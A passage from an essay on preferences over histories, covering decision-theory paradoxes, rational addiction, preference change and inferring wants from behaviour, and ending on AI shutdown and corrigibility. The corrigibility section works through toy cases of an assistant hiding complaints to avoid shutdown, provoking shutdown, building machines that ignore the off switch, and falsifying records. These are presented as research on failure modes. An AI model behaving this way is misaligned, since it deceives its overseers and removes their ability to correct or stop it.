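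For deciding what to build, Schwarz's and Broome's positions are more similar than they sound, because both require the designer to have a view about what is worth wanting. A designer who follows Broome doesn't count the lock on Alice's app as a difference between outcomes, while one who follows Schwarz counts it but calls a desire to change locks unreasonable.

### A polite guest and a slice of cake

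Baccelli and Mongin (*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, 2021) think these rules miss the main problems. They prefer Dreier's rule to Broome's, but doubt that we can often apply it. Asking people how they distinguish outcomes works in simple cases, but in harder ones the theorist's distinctions may mean nothing to them.

Their simplest case comes from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest choosing from a small, a medium and a large slice of cake takes the medium one. When there are only the small and medium slices, she takes the small one. This breaks a basic condition, that an option chosen from a set should still be chosen when other options are removed. But the guest is only avoiding the largest slice out of politeness. We can redescribe the medium slice as "the second largest" in the first case and "the largest" in the second. The two sets of options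 then no longer overlap in the way the condition requires, so she can't break it.

Baccelli and Mongin find three defects in this kind of defence:

- It is often trivial. The condition survives only because it no longer applies to the choice, whereas a good defence would use the condition to explain the choice.
- It can be incomplete, when somebody redescribes the awkward outcomes and leaves similar ones alone.
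- It is isolated from the rest of decision theory, which already has detailed models of politeness, regret and disappointment.

They therefore ask what happens when we develop each redescription with those models. The redescription works fairly well for Sen's guest. One existing theory adds a list of the options that a norm forbids in each situation and keeps most of the usual conditions on choice. This removes the isolation but not the triviality, because the medium slice is forbidden when it is the largest, so the revised condition again doesn't apply.

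The second case is a paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Somebody draws one of 100 numbered balls, and the prizes are in millions of francs.

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. But the two choices differ only for balls 12 to 100, and within each choice both options pay the same on those balls. The sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, therefore requires the same decision both times. The usual defence of Allais's view is that getting nothing on ball 11 brings bitter regret in the first choice, where the safe option guaranteed 100 million, and much less in the second.

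That description is incomplete, because someone who takes the safe option and draws ball 3 may regret missing 500 million. Baccelli and Mongin complete it with standard theories of regret, which compare the two options ball by ball. The regrets are the same in both choices, so these theories can't explain why anyone would decide one differently from the other.

Disappointment works better because it compares a prize with the average payout of the same option. The risky option pays 139 million on average in the first choice and 50 million in the second, so drawing ball 11 is more disappointing in the first. Suppose each million is worth one point, and each million by which the prize falls short of the average costs 1.09 points. The safe option then wins the first choice by 100 to 99.65, and the risky one wins the second by 0.95 to 0.33. (Baccelli and Mongin use a rule that looks only at the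 worst result, but on their figures that rule favours the safe option both times. Weighing the results by probability gives the pattern they need.)

They count this as a failure because the value of a prize on one ball depends on the prizes on the others, which violates the sure-thing principle. But these scores are expected utilities if the outcome includes the disappointment. The principle then holds because the options no longer share any outcomes. So a defender of expected utility can accommodate Allais, though only in the trivial way that Baccelli and Mongin object to.

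They are most favourable to a defence against Daniel Ellsberg's paradox. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, which seem to come from a dislike of not knowing the odds.

Theorists can explain this by separating uncertainty about what is in the urn from uncertainty about which ball comes out. For instance, an agent could take the square root of the chance of winning for each possible urn, then average the results. If each of the two unknown balls is independently as likely to be black as yellow, a bet on red scores 0.58 and a bet on black 0.49, while "black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.80. The theory predicts Ellsberg's preferences, so the defence isn't trivial.

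In an earlier paper, Mongin and Baccelli judged that redescription failed for Ellsberg as well as Allais. Even the more generous verdict gives little support to the proposed repair. The successful version changes the uncertainties and the rule for combining them, but leaves the outcomes alone. Because of the square root, scores no longer add up in proportion to their probabilities, so the proof of dynamic consistency doesn't apply.

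The mother's defence does reasonably well on these tests. It treats both children alike, so it isn't incomplete. It needn't be isolated either, because Bradley and Stefánsson trace her preference to a general attitude, that a half chance of getting something can be worth more than half as much as getting it for certain. If each child's half chance is worth 0.6 of a treat, tossing a coin is worth 1.2 treats in total, compared with 1 for giving the treat to one child outright. They use the same idea to explain Ellsberg's preferences. But her preference still satisfies independence only because the outcomes in her two options no longer match.

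### A change of mind as a difference between outcomes

Suppose Alice asks for a burger on Tuesday and gets one. In one history, she had asked the assistant on Monday to refuse her burgers, while in another she had never mentioned them. Her dinner, her money and her wishes on Tuesday are the same in both. Under Broome's rule, the assistant may score these histories differently only if the abandoned request could justify a preference between them.

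People who think that Pyotr's wife owes something to his youthful ideals will say that it could, while those who agree with Brandt that past wishes carry no weight will say that it couldn't and that the two histories are one outcome. On the second view, the assistant might still refuse the burger because it is unhealthy, but not because Alice once asked it to. Broome's rule can't settle whether past wishes count, because we have to decide that before we can apply the rule.

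Some changes of mind are easier to classify. Alice might ask for a salad because she has read about her condition, or because the assistant spent the night frightening her. Most people would accept this difference as a reason to prefer the first history, even if she eats the same salad and enjoys it equally. A designer who follows Broome may therefore penalise manipulation. The same applies to Bob, who might have changed his beliefs because of good evidence or because a recommender wore him down.

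The rule also restricts the assistant that pays to lock and unlock the app. If nobody has a reason to care about the lock, then Alice being $4 poorer because of the fees is the same outcome as Alice being $4 poorer because the assistant lost the money. The assistant can treat paying both fees as its best plan only if it would be equally glad to lose her money in other ways. An assistant that is careful with her money everywhere else therefore cannot justify paying the fees.

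But Broome's rule only determines which outcomes are distinct. Once "request honoured" and "request broken" count as different, a utility function can give the higher score to either. An assistant that breaks every request on purpose could pass, unless the designer adds that honouring a request is better than breaking it, other things being equal. The function also needs a weight for that consideration.

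Dreier's rule has a different problem when the agent serves somebody else. If we use the assistant's own preferences, a designer can make any difference count by building in a preference about it. If we use Alice's, the list of outcomes may change when her preferences do, but a fixed utility function needs a fixed list. Pettigrew's solution was to include any detail that matters to a past, present or possible future self, but an assistant might then persuade Alice to care about locked apps and so give itself an excuse for the fees. Under Broome's rule, persuading her wouldn't be enough, because she would also need a good reason to care. Somebody other than Alice may then have to decide which of her concerns are reasonable.

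## Smokers and moral judges: testing the idea on data

Judging whether Alice's concerns are reasonable requires knowing what she wants, and her behaviour may not show it. Suppose she orders salads all winter and burgers all spring. Her tastes may have changed, or she may always have wanted a long run of one dish followed by a long run of the other. She may also have been too busy in spring to read the menu. Economists have tried to separate explanations like these using data on smokers, and AI researchers have tried using people's choices about which patient should receive a kidney.

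### Stable tastes and a stock of past consumption

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everybody. This seems to conflict with the economist Alfred Marshall's observation that the more good music people hear, the more they tend to want. Stigler and Becker reply that people want musical appreciation, which they produce from listening time and skill. If a beginner gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of listening and an experienced listener gets two, the experienced listener needs half as much time for each unit. He therefore consumes more appreciation, although his taste for it hasn't changed.

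They treat heroin as the reverse case. Each dose reduces the euphoria from later doses. If the user's demand for euphoria hardly responds to its cost, he takes more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria.

Stigler and Becker object to explaining behavior by changing tastes because anyone can use them to explain anything. Explanations based on prices and incomes are more restricted, because people generally buy less of something when it costs more. But nobody can see a stock of musical skill either, and an economist who could invent a new stock for every puzzle could also explain anything. Their idea therefore needs a model that limits what the stock can do.

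### What a smoker does when a tax is coming

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, provide one. A person's utility at time t is

u(t) = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)],

where c is her consumption of cigarettes, y is her consumption of everything else, and S is a stock built up by past smoking. The stock changes at the rate

dS/dt = c(t) − δS(t) − h[D(t)].

Smoking adds to it, a fraction δ (delta) of it fades in each unit of time, and spending D can make it fade faster. Over a life of length T, the person maximises

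U = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−σt) u[y(t), c(t), S(t)] dt,

where σ (sigma) is the rate at which she discounts the future. This is a fixed utility function over histories in which the past matters only through one number. Since the discounting is exponential, she is also dynamically consistent.

A larger stock of past smoking makes a smoker worse off, but it can also make her next cigarette more valuable to her. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if smoking more now leads her to smoke more later. They define the full price of a cigarette as the shop price plus the value of the harm it will do later.

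A small example shows what follows. A smoker plans for two years without discounting, and the second year's stock equals the number of packs she smoked per week in the first. If she smokes c packs a week at price p with stock S, the year is worth

10c − ½c² + ½cS − 9S − pc.

1. In the second year, she smokes until another pack is worth nothing to her, which gives c₂ = 10 − p₂ + ½c₁.
2. Each pack in the first year causes harm of 9 in the second, but adds ½c₂ to her enjoyment of smoking then. Its future cost is therefore 9 − ½c₂.
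3. In the first year, she smokes until another pack is worth only its full price, so c₁ = 10 − p₁ − (9 − ½c₂).
4. If the price is 2 in both years, the solution is c₁ = 4 and c₂ = 10.
5. If she knows that the price will rise to 5 in the second year, the solution is c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 6.

| | Price stays at 2 | Price will rise to 5 in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker who looks ahead | 4 packs, then 10 | 2 packs, then 6 |
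| Smoker who ignores the future | 8 packs, then 12 | 8 packs, then 9 |

The smoker who looks ahead halves her smoking in the first year, before the price rises. She expects to smoke less next year, so the habit will bring her less enjoyment to offset its harm, which raises the full price of a pack today from 6 to 8. Becker and Murphy prove that in their model an expected future price rise lowers current consumption exactly when the good is addictive in their sense. They regard this as a major way to tell rational addiction from short-sighted habit.

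They also argue that their theory differs in substance from theories of changing preferences. In many of those theories, a person has several personalities that struggle for control, and the one that doesn't want to smoke might enrol in a course to restrain the one that does. In their model, the person has one plan and keeps to it.

But the price test can't show which kind of theory is right. Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, note that Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi built a version of the model in which smokers give extra weight to the present and so break their plans. These smokers also react to announced taxes, and no sharp test on smoking data can distinguish the two versions.

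A real change of taste can fit as well. Suppose the smoker's tastes change as her stock grows, and she plans for each future self to be satisfied by its own standards. She then maximises the same sum and smokes the same number of packs. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, S is part of her cognitive state and she maximises real-time reward. As in Bob's case, this doesn't settle whose evaluation should count. An assistant that shared her utility function would never hide her cigarettes, since Becker and Murphy hold that addicts would be even unhappier without the drug. But if her tastes really change, we can ask whether the assistant should listen to the woman who didn't want to become a smoker.

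### Cigarettes and milk

Becker and Murphy's early evidence came from health warnings. In the eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964, cigarette consumption per person fell by an estimated 34 per cent. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third over the same period, although most of the harm to them lay decades away. This counts against the view that smokers ignore the future completely. It doesn't show that their tastes stayed the same, since people may also have come to dislike smoking.

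Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested the prediction about prices. The standard equation for such tests is

c(t) = a₀ + a₁c(t−1) + a₂p(t) + a₃c(t+1),

so this year's consumption depends on this year's price and on consumption in the years before and after. In a rational addict, a₁ and a₃ are both positive, and a₃/a₁ is her discount factor. Something that affects smoking in all three years could distort the estimates, so Becker and colleagues used past and future prices to isolate the part of past and future smoking that prices explain.

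The results tended to support the theory. Lower prices in the past or the future went with more smoking in the present. Consumption also responded almost twice as strongly to a price change in the long run as in the short run, as we would expect if a habit takes time to shrink. The researchers concluded that a higher federal tax on cigarettes would raise considerably less extra revenue in the long run than at first.

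Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the same kind of test to Canadian data on cigarettes, milk, eggs and oranges. Milk appeared to be rationally addictive, more so than cigarettes.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose nobody looks ahead, and each year's milk consumption, measured from its average, is 0.9 times the previous year's plus a random change. Consumption then drifts slowly, so each year tends to resemble the years before and after it. If we ignore prices and estimate this year's consumption from those two years, each coefficient is 0.9/(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.50. Both are positive and their ratio is 1, so milk drinkers seem to plan ahead and not discount the future at all.

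Auld and Grootendorst's simulations show that using prices to isolate part of the variation in consumption often fails to prevent this mistake. False signs of addiction were likely when consumption drifted slowly, or when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand. Auld and Grootendorst conclude that data of this kind will often be insufficient to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence.

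Dragone and Raggi reply that the equation is at fault. They leave out next year's consumption and test directly whether people respond to next year's price. In their simulations of this version, persistence alone did not produce false evidence of foresight. The table gives their estimates from the same Canadian data, with standard errors for the last column in brackets.

| | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of this year's price | Effect of next year's price |
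|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 | −0.093 | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.772 | −0.478 | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.832 | −0.087 | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 | −0.634 | 0.136 (0.120) |

Consumption of all four goods is persistent, but cigarettes are the only good for which we can be confident that next year's price matters. This is an improvement, though the evidence is only one national figure a year for each good. Milk fails the test narrowly, with an estimate 1.7 standard errors from zero. An effect in either direction counts in Dragone and Raggi's test, since people might stock up before a price rise, so milk would have passed if its estimate had been slightly more precise. It would still have failed under Becker and Murphy's stricter prediction that the effect must be negative.

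These tests depended very little on the assumption that smokers have some stable utility function over histories. If smokers had bought more before a tax rise, an economist could have said they were stocking up, and if they hadn't reacted, that they discounted the future very heavily. Becker and Murphy accept that a completely short-sighted person is formally rational by their definition, and the second smoker in the example has the same yearly utility as the first. The theory rules out behaviour only because it lets the past matter through a single stock and because economists expect smokers to give the future some weight. Even then, as the milk result shows, data can fit the theory for reasons unrelated to addiction.

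### Sixty pairs of kidney patients

Smokers' purchases show what they do but not what they think they ought to do. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people for moral judgements on several occasions. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and decided which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, including number of dependent children, years of life to be gained, time on the waiting list and any past violent crimes.

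Participants completed up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and the facts reordered each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when the facts mostly favoured one patient, and changed their answers more often when the facts were more evenly balanced. In one of the lopsided pairs, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second only 10, but the second had the better claim on all seven other facts.

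Keswani and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the changes aren't just random noise. They also found more changes among people who used more of the facts, and somewhat more among people who took longer to decide. But a fixed preference with a little random error would also produce more changes on balanced pairs, because a small error can reverse a close decision but not a lopsided one.

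To look for deeper changes, they fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. Models from sessions further apart in time tended to agree less. The correlation (−0.12) was weak but unlikely to be a coincidence. This is better evidence of change, because constant noise would make sessions a week apart disagree no more than sessions two days apart, but growing boredom could also explain the pattern.

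They also divided people into four groups, according to whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median.

| Group | People | How their fitted models changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | Relied increasingly on the facts that mattered most to them |
| Stable answers, unstable models | 49 | Also came to rely on fewer facts |
| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | Used many facts throughout, with little change |
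| Unstable answers, unstable models | 153 | Used many facts and kept changing their weights |

Unstable people were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80 per cent of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. The network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. They also trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on everyone's answers together. Its gap was smaller, at 5 points, but it made more errors in every group.

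These gaps alone don't show that anyone's preferences changed. Even if preferences never change, the best possible predictor is wrong 5 per cent of the time for a person who gives her usual answer 95 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent of the time for one who gives it 80 per cent of the time. The researchers found stronger evidence when they trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones. In three of the four sessions they tried, errors for the last group grew as more questions separated the test from the training.

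The repeated pairs could support a sharper test. Each appeared twice in a session, so changes within a session can be used to estimate momentary noise. If a person changes 10 per cent of her answers within a session and 10 per cent between sessions, nothing suggests that her views have moved. If the second figure is 25 per cent, something has changed between the two days, though it may only be a passing influence such as how much she slept. Keswani and colleagues' measure of stable answers combines both kinds of repetition.

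### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow a change in someone's preferences if the change is legitimate, for example because the person has thought more about the cases or adopted new values. It should ignore changes that come from tiredness, wandering attention or anything else with no moral significance.

This distinction is hard to apply to their own data because the choices look the same under two different explanations. The people who came to rely on fewer facts may have been tired and looking for a quick way through the questions, in which case an AI should follow their earlier answers. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones.

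Technical methods also exist for both situations. One gives more weight to a person's latest choices, and another makes training less sensitive to random errors. Using the method meant for one situation can do harm in the other.

A utility function over histories adds a third possibility. Suppose a judge chooses patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday, though the patients' claims have not changed.

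| Why she switched | Whom an AI should choose for her next |
|---|---|
| She has thought about it and now gives more weight to dependent children | B |
| She was tired on Thursday and read only the first few facts | A |
| She thinks equally strong claims should take turns | A, because B had the last turn |

The third judge, like the mother with one treat, cares about fairness over the whole sequence and has never changed her mind. This explanation is unlikely in the kidney study because the researchers disguised the repeated pairs, but an assistant handling real requests would have to consider it.

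Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over a long period, don't reveal why people changed, and they recommend asking for reasons as well. That would help in many cases. For example, a judge could explain that she was taking turns. But people can be wrong about their reasons, so the researchers would still need a way to decide when to believe them.

### Why behaviour can't separate wants from mistakes

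In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. Her policy π is the planner applied to the reward function, so p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the person's policy π, and behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For π, one such planner is the p that produces π no matter what the person wants.

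Suppose Alice always orders a salad on Monday and a burger on Tuesday. At least four descriptions fit.

| What Alice wants | How she chooses | What a helpful assistant would order on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| A salad on Monday and a burger on Tuesday | Picks what she wants most | A burger |
| A salad on both days | Gives in to temptation by Tuesday | A salad |
| A burger on Monday and a salad on Tuesday | Always picks what she wants least | A salad |
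| Nothing in particular | Orders a salad and then a burger whatever she wants | Either |

The first row repeats Shah's construction, in which every policy maximises something. Armstrong and Mindermann allow for mistakes, so the same policy can also minimise something or be unrelated to what the person wants.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest description. Unlike the complexity penalties that help to predict a moving triangle, this one has to separate descriptions that all predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it picks the wrong ones:

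1. Any pair of planner and reward is enough to work out the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The first, third and fourth rows take only a few extra words once we have described the policy, so they are about as simple as a description can be.
3. A realistic account of a person, with her particular temptations and blind spots, contains more information than the policy does and so takes longer to write down.
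4. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the length. Even if we found the right description, one with exactly the opposite wants would be nearly as simple.

A description's complexity again depends on the language it is written in, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible account of Alice is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that their conclusion holds in any reasonable language, but there is no settled definition of "reasonable".

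Watching for longer doesn't help either, because the problem remains even when the observer knows the person's policy perfectly. Suppose an assistant begins with odds of 60 to 40 that Alice wants the burger on Tuesday rather than being tempted by it. Both descriptions predict all her orders equally well, so by Bayes' rule the odds are still 60 to 40 after a thousand dinners. Whatever policy an assistant follows when it knows nothing about someone's reward function, there is some reward function for which it does at least half as badly as the worst case across all policies and reward functions.

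### What a record of attitudes leaves open

The proposed repair puts the principal's attitudes into the history, but this doesn't supply the missing information. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their results also cover people whose behaviour depends on the past, because the state can include the whole history. A longer record gives the observer a more detailed policy to explain, but the same kinds of description still fit it.

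Alice's reports about herself have the same problem, because telling the assistant "I want a burger" is also behavior. She may say it because she wants one or because a craving makes her say it, and either explanation fits her words, given a suitable planner.

Suppose instead that the assistant could read her cognitive state θ directly. It would see that on Tuesday she rated the burger at 10 and the salad at 0, and it might also see that she was hungry and had forgotten her doctor's advice. Somebody would still have to decide whether those facts made the rating a mistake. Bob and Diana had identical ratings but seemed to call for different treatment, and here even one person's ratings don't settle what she wants.

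The assistant is still consistent. Suppose the right dinner is worth 10 points. With its odds of 60 to 40, the assistant expects 6 points from the burger and 4 from the salad, so it orders burgers for life. An assistant with the opposite odds would order salads for life. Both keep to their plans, and neither could be led to change its plan by seeing Alice behave in a way that both descriptions predict.

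The same uncertainty affects attempts to penalise manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI may be manipulating or overriding someone's preferences when it pushes her into situations where her behaviour serves her own reward function very badly. An assistant that shows Alice pictures of burgers on Tuesday is helping her under the first description in the table and exploiting her under the second. We can't tell which description is correct just by recording the pictures in the history.

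Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to build in what they call normative assumptions about what people want or what mistakes they make, which can't be learned from observation. They expect people to share many of these assumptions, since people often agree on when somebody else is being irrational. Economists make such an assumption when they take smokers to be maximising utility and then infer that utility from what the smokers buy.

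Keswani and colleagues also made an assumption. In each session, they included two pairs in which one patient would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney. They assumed that any participant who chose that patient wasn't paying attention, and discarded the session. The choices couldn't prove this, since someone might have sincerely wanted that patient to have the kidney, but hardly anyone would object to the assumption. It is much harder to find an assumption that separates the judges who grew tired from those who made up their minds.

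## An agent told to switch itself off

An off switch avoids some of this uncertainty. When Alice presses a button that tells her assistant to stop, it should stop, even though she wanted it to work before. It doesn't have to work out whether she is tired, better informed or just bored with it. But an assistant that predicts the press may be able to prevent it, much as a recommender can change what a viewer wants.

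### Two goals and a button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. They study the simplest kind of correction, shutdown, in a three-step model. The agent takes an action a₁, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button (o), and takes a final action a₂. Its utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores the complete history. If nobody presses the button, U equals U_N, the score for normal work. If somebody does, U equals U_S, which rewards shutting down.

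Soares and colleagues want U to meet five requirements:

- The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

Suppose Alice's assistant runs her online shop, and at noon she can press a button that tells it to shut down. If the assistant leaves her alone in the morning, there is a 50 per cent chance that she will press it. The assistant could instead spend the morning hiding customers' complaints from her, which lowers the chance to 10 per cent, or annoying her, which raises it to 90 per cent. A normal afternoon's work is worth 10, but either of these would reduce that to 9. Shutting down after she presses the button is worth c.

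| What the assistant does in the morning | Expected score if c = 0 | If c = 10 | If c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves Alice alone | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Hides complaints | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Annoys her | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

When c is 0, hiding complaints is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1, so the assistant deceives Alice to keep working. When c is 20, it provokes her into switching it off. It leaves her alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering lowers the payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, that range shrinks to roughly 9.78 to 10.03. The right value of c also depends on how much the afternoon is worth. If a large order makes it worth 30, a c of 10 is too low and the assistant hides the complaints.

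The assistant is dynamically consistent in all three columns. In the morning it plans to shut down if Alice presses the button, and at noon it follows that plan. Its utility function also scores whole histories, so neither property prevents the deception.

### Compensating the agent for being switched off

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person watching an AI with a finger on a detonator. The AI then has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong's idea is to make it indifferent to what that person does. Soares and colleagues use a version that adds a correction to the score after a press:

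f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁].

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. If Alice's assistant leaves her alone, its expected utility is 10 whether or not she presses the button. If it hides complaints or annoys her, its expected utility is 9 either way. It therefore leaves her alone for any value of c, however small the loss from interfering. Once she has pressed the button, the assistant can't change f(a₁), so it gets the highest utility by shutting down.

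Soares and colleagues found two serious problems, one of which concerns the machines an agent builds. Suppose the assistant writes software for the shop's packing machines, and making them stop when the button is pressed would reduce its normal score from 10 to 9.99. If they keep running dangerously after a press, U_S is −1,000 instead of 0. The correction is then 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the assistant still gets 10 after a press. Since 10 is more than 9.99, it builds machines that don't stop. The correction cancels the effect on its score of any harm that appears only after a press, so the assistant won't give up any of its normal score to prevent that harm.

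The other problem is that the agent can raise its expected score by arranging to be switched off after bad news. In their example, it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it just watches the toss. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal score given no press would be 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 after tails, so building the arm raises its expected score to 10. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after any bad news, so that people would switch it off.

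Both problems arise because the agent chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press the button. Soares and colleagues conclude that the shutdown problem is unsolved and that a solution may require giving up utility maximisation.

### Whether people stay in control along the way

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2021 that an agent should have preferences about things other than the future state of the world. In his sketch, an AI scores every plan twice, once for how well it fits the idea "there will be lots of paperclips" and once for how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The AI then picks the plan with the best combined score.

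The word "remain" changes which plan the AI chooses. Suppose the AI can either make paperclips worth 10 points under human supervision, or take over every factory for a year, make paperclips worth 15, and then hand everything back. Human control is worth another 10. If people only have to end up in control, the takeover scores 25 and the supervised plan 20. If they have to remain in control throughout, the takeover scores only 15, so the AI chooses the supervised plan.

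Byrnes expects such an AI to protect its own correctability, because a plan to build an uncontrollable successor would score badly on control. Utility indifference fails to give an agent this incentive. He also doubts that the AI would be much less capable, since people invented rocket engines even though they care about how they act as well as what they achieve. He leaves open how an AI would learn the idea of human control and what would happen in situations where the idea no longer clearly applies.

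In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) suggests including the request to stop in the history. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep working if nobody has asked it to stop, and to stop if somebody has. The request is also evidence that carrying on might do harm.

This explains why an agent would obey, but the agent could still prefer a day on which nobody tells it to switch off. Alice's assistant hid the complaints for that reason when c was 0. It would have no such motive if it valued her warning as information or cared about not deceiving her. Soares and colleagues doubt that treating people's reactions as information is enough. They imagine an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction and is unsure how. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still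 resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

They are also wary of adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because the agent would then search for ways to influence people that the penalties don't cover. A commenter made the same objection to Byrnes, that an AI good at planning would find plans that fool its test for human control. Byrnes replied with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. The idea of saving it is part of her own thinking, so she would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe she had succeeded. But he accepted that Sally and a colleague with the same goal could disagree about strange cases, and that an AI's idea of control could differ from ours in the same way.

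### Objections to preferences over histories

Some commenters doubted that Byrnes had moved away from consequences, since a history consists of events in the world. One pointed out that states contain records, so if somebody writes down everything that happens in a logbook, a preference about the logbook's final contents has the same effect as a preference about the whole history. Byrnes answered that the AI will falsify the logbook if it can, and that if nobody can alter the logbook, the AI effectively has a preference about the history.

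A harder objection concerns the phrase "able to switch it off". Alice is able to switch off her assistant if it would stop when she pressed the button. On a day when she doesn't press it, the events alone may not show whether it would have stopped. And if the function only rewards a match between pressing and stopping, the assistant can score well by persuading her never to press. Byrnes suggested judging each history with full knowledge of it, including the AI's reasoning, and marking down any in which the AI disables the switch or manipulates people. The commenter thought this might work but could be circular, because the score would depend on the reasoning of the agent trying to maximise it.

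If a single history can't show whether someone could have switched off the assistant, a designer has to place a condition on the assistant's whole policy, as with the ban on influencing Bob. The proof of dynamic consistency doesn't cover such conditions. A history can still record that the switch was working all day, which may be close enough in simple cases.

The same commenter cited a finding by the researcher Alex Turner that preferences over trajectories lead to more power-seeking than preferences over states. For example, suppose shutting down leaves an agent with one possible history, while staying on lets it turn left or right twice and finish in one of two rooms. Staying on then adds four possible histories but only two final states. If every final state is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it prefers to stay on in two cases out of three. This rises to four out of five if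 the agent has preferences over histories instead, with each equally likely to be its favourite.

Byrnes replied that he meant the broadest class of preferences. A rule against turning left at this moment is a preference over histories, because it ranks every history with that left turn below the rest, but it gives an agent little reason to seek power. The commenter agreed that the argument for power-seeking doesn't apply to agents that care only about the short term. The count also assumes that the function is drawn at random, but a designer would choose one on purpose. Still, the count is a warning that an agent with the wrong function over histories would probably resist being switched off.

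That breadth raises the vacuity objection. Byrnes had cited Shah's construction, and in a 2025 discussion he accepted its consequence, writing that utility functions imply nothing about behaviour until somebody adds constraints. The other participant suggested the constraint that simpler functions are more likely, because something inside the AI has to implement the function.

They also argued about what earlier writers had meant. A reader had already pointed out that the function in *Corrigibility* scores complete histories, and Byrnes had corrected his post. The 2025 participant also argued that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the paper's authors, thinks of utility as a score for whole worlds. Such a function could score diamonds highly in one age and paperclips in the next. Byrnes answered that an agent that cares about the years 3000 and 4000 still cares only about the future. His distinction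 depends on whether events during the agent's own course of action count. The other participant couldn't see the difference, since "the humans remain in control" is a preference about every moment from now on.

The critics are right about the paper itself, since its formula is explicit. Moving from final states to histories can't be the whole solution, because the functions that made Alice's assistant hide complaints already scored histories. Byrnes suggests what the score should reward. His critic asked him to write this as an explicit function for a toy world, and suspected that multiplying a score for the task by a score for control would favour some plans that nobody wants. Byrnes replied that he was only rebutting the claim that such an approach must fail.

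### Comparing only histories of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, starts from the narrow range of safe values for c. An agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short history and a long one only if they are exactly equally good, so any slight improvement to either creates a preference. An agent with a gap in its preferences can still lack a preference after such an improvement. Thornley therefore proposes agents with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown.

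Such an agent still ranks complete histories. It might prefer earning $100 over two days to earning $3 over two days, but have no preference between either of these and earning $1 on one day before being switched off. No utility function can represent this, because the one-day history would need the same utility as both two-day histories, whose utilities differ. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent has no preference between two options if it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other.

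He then derives how the agent acts when it is uncertain how long it will run:

1. Given POST and three further conditions, the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give some chance to the same set of lengths.
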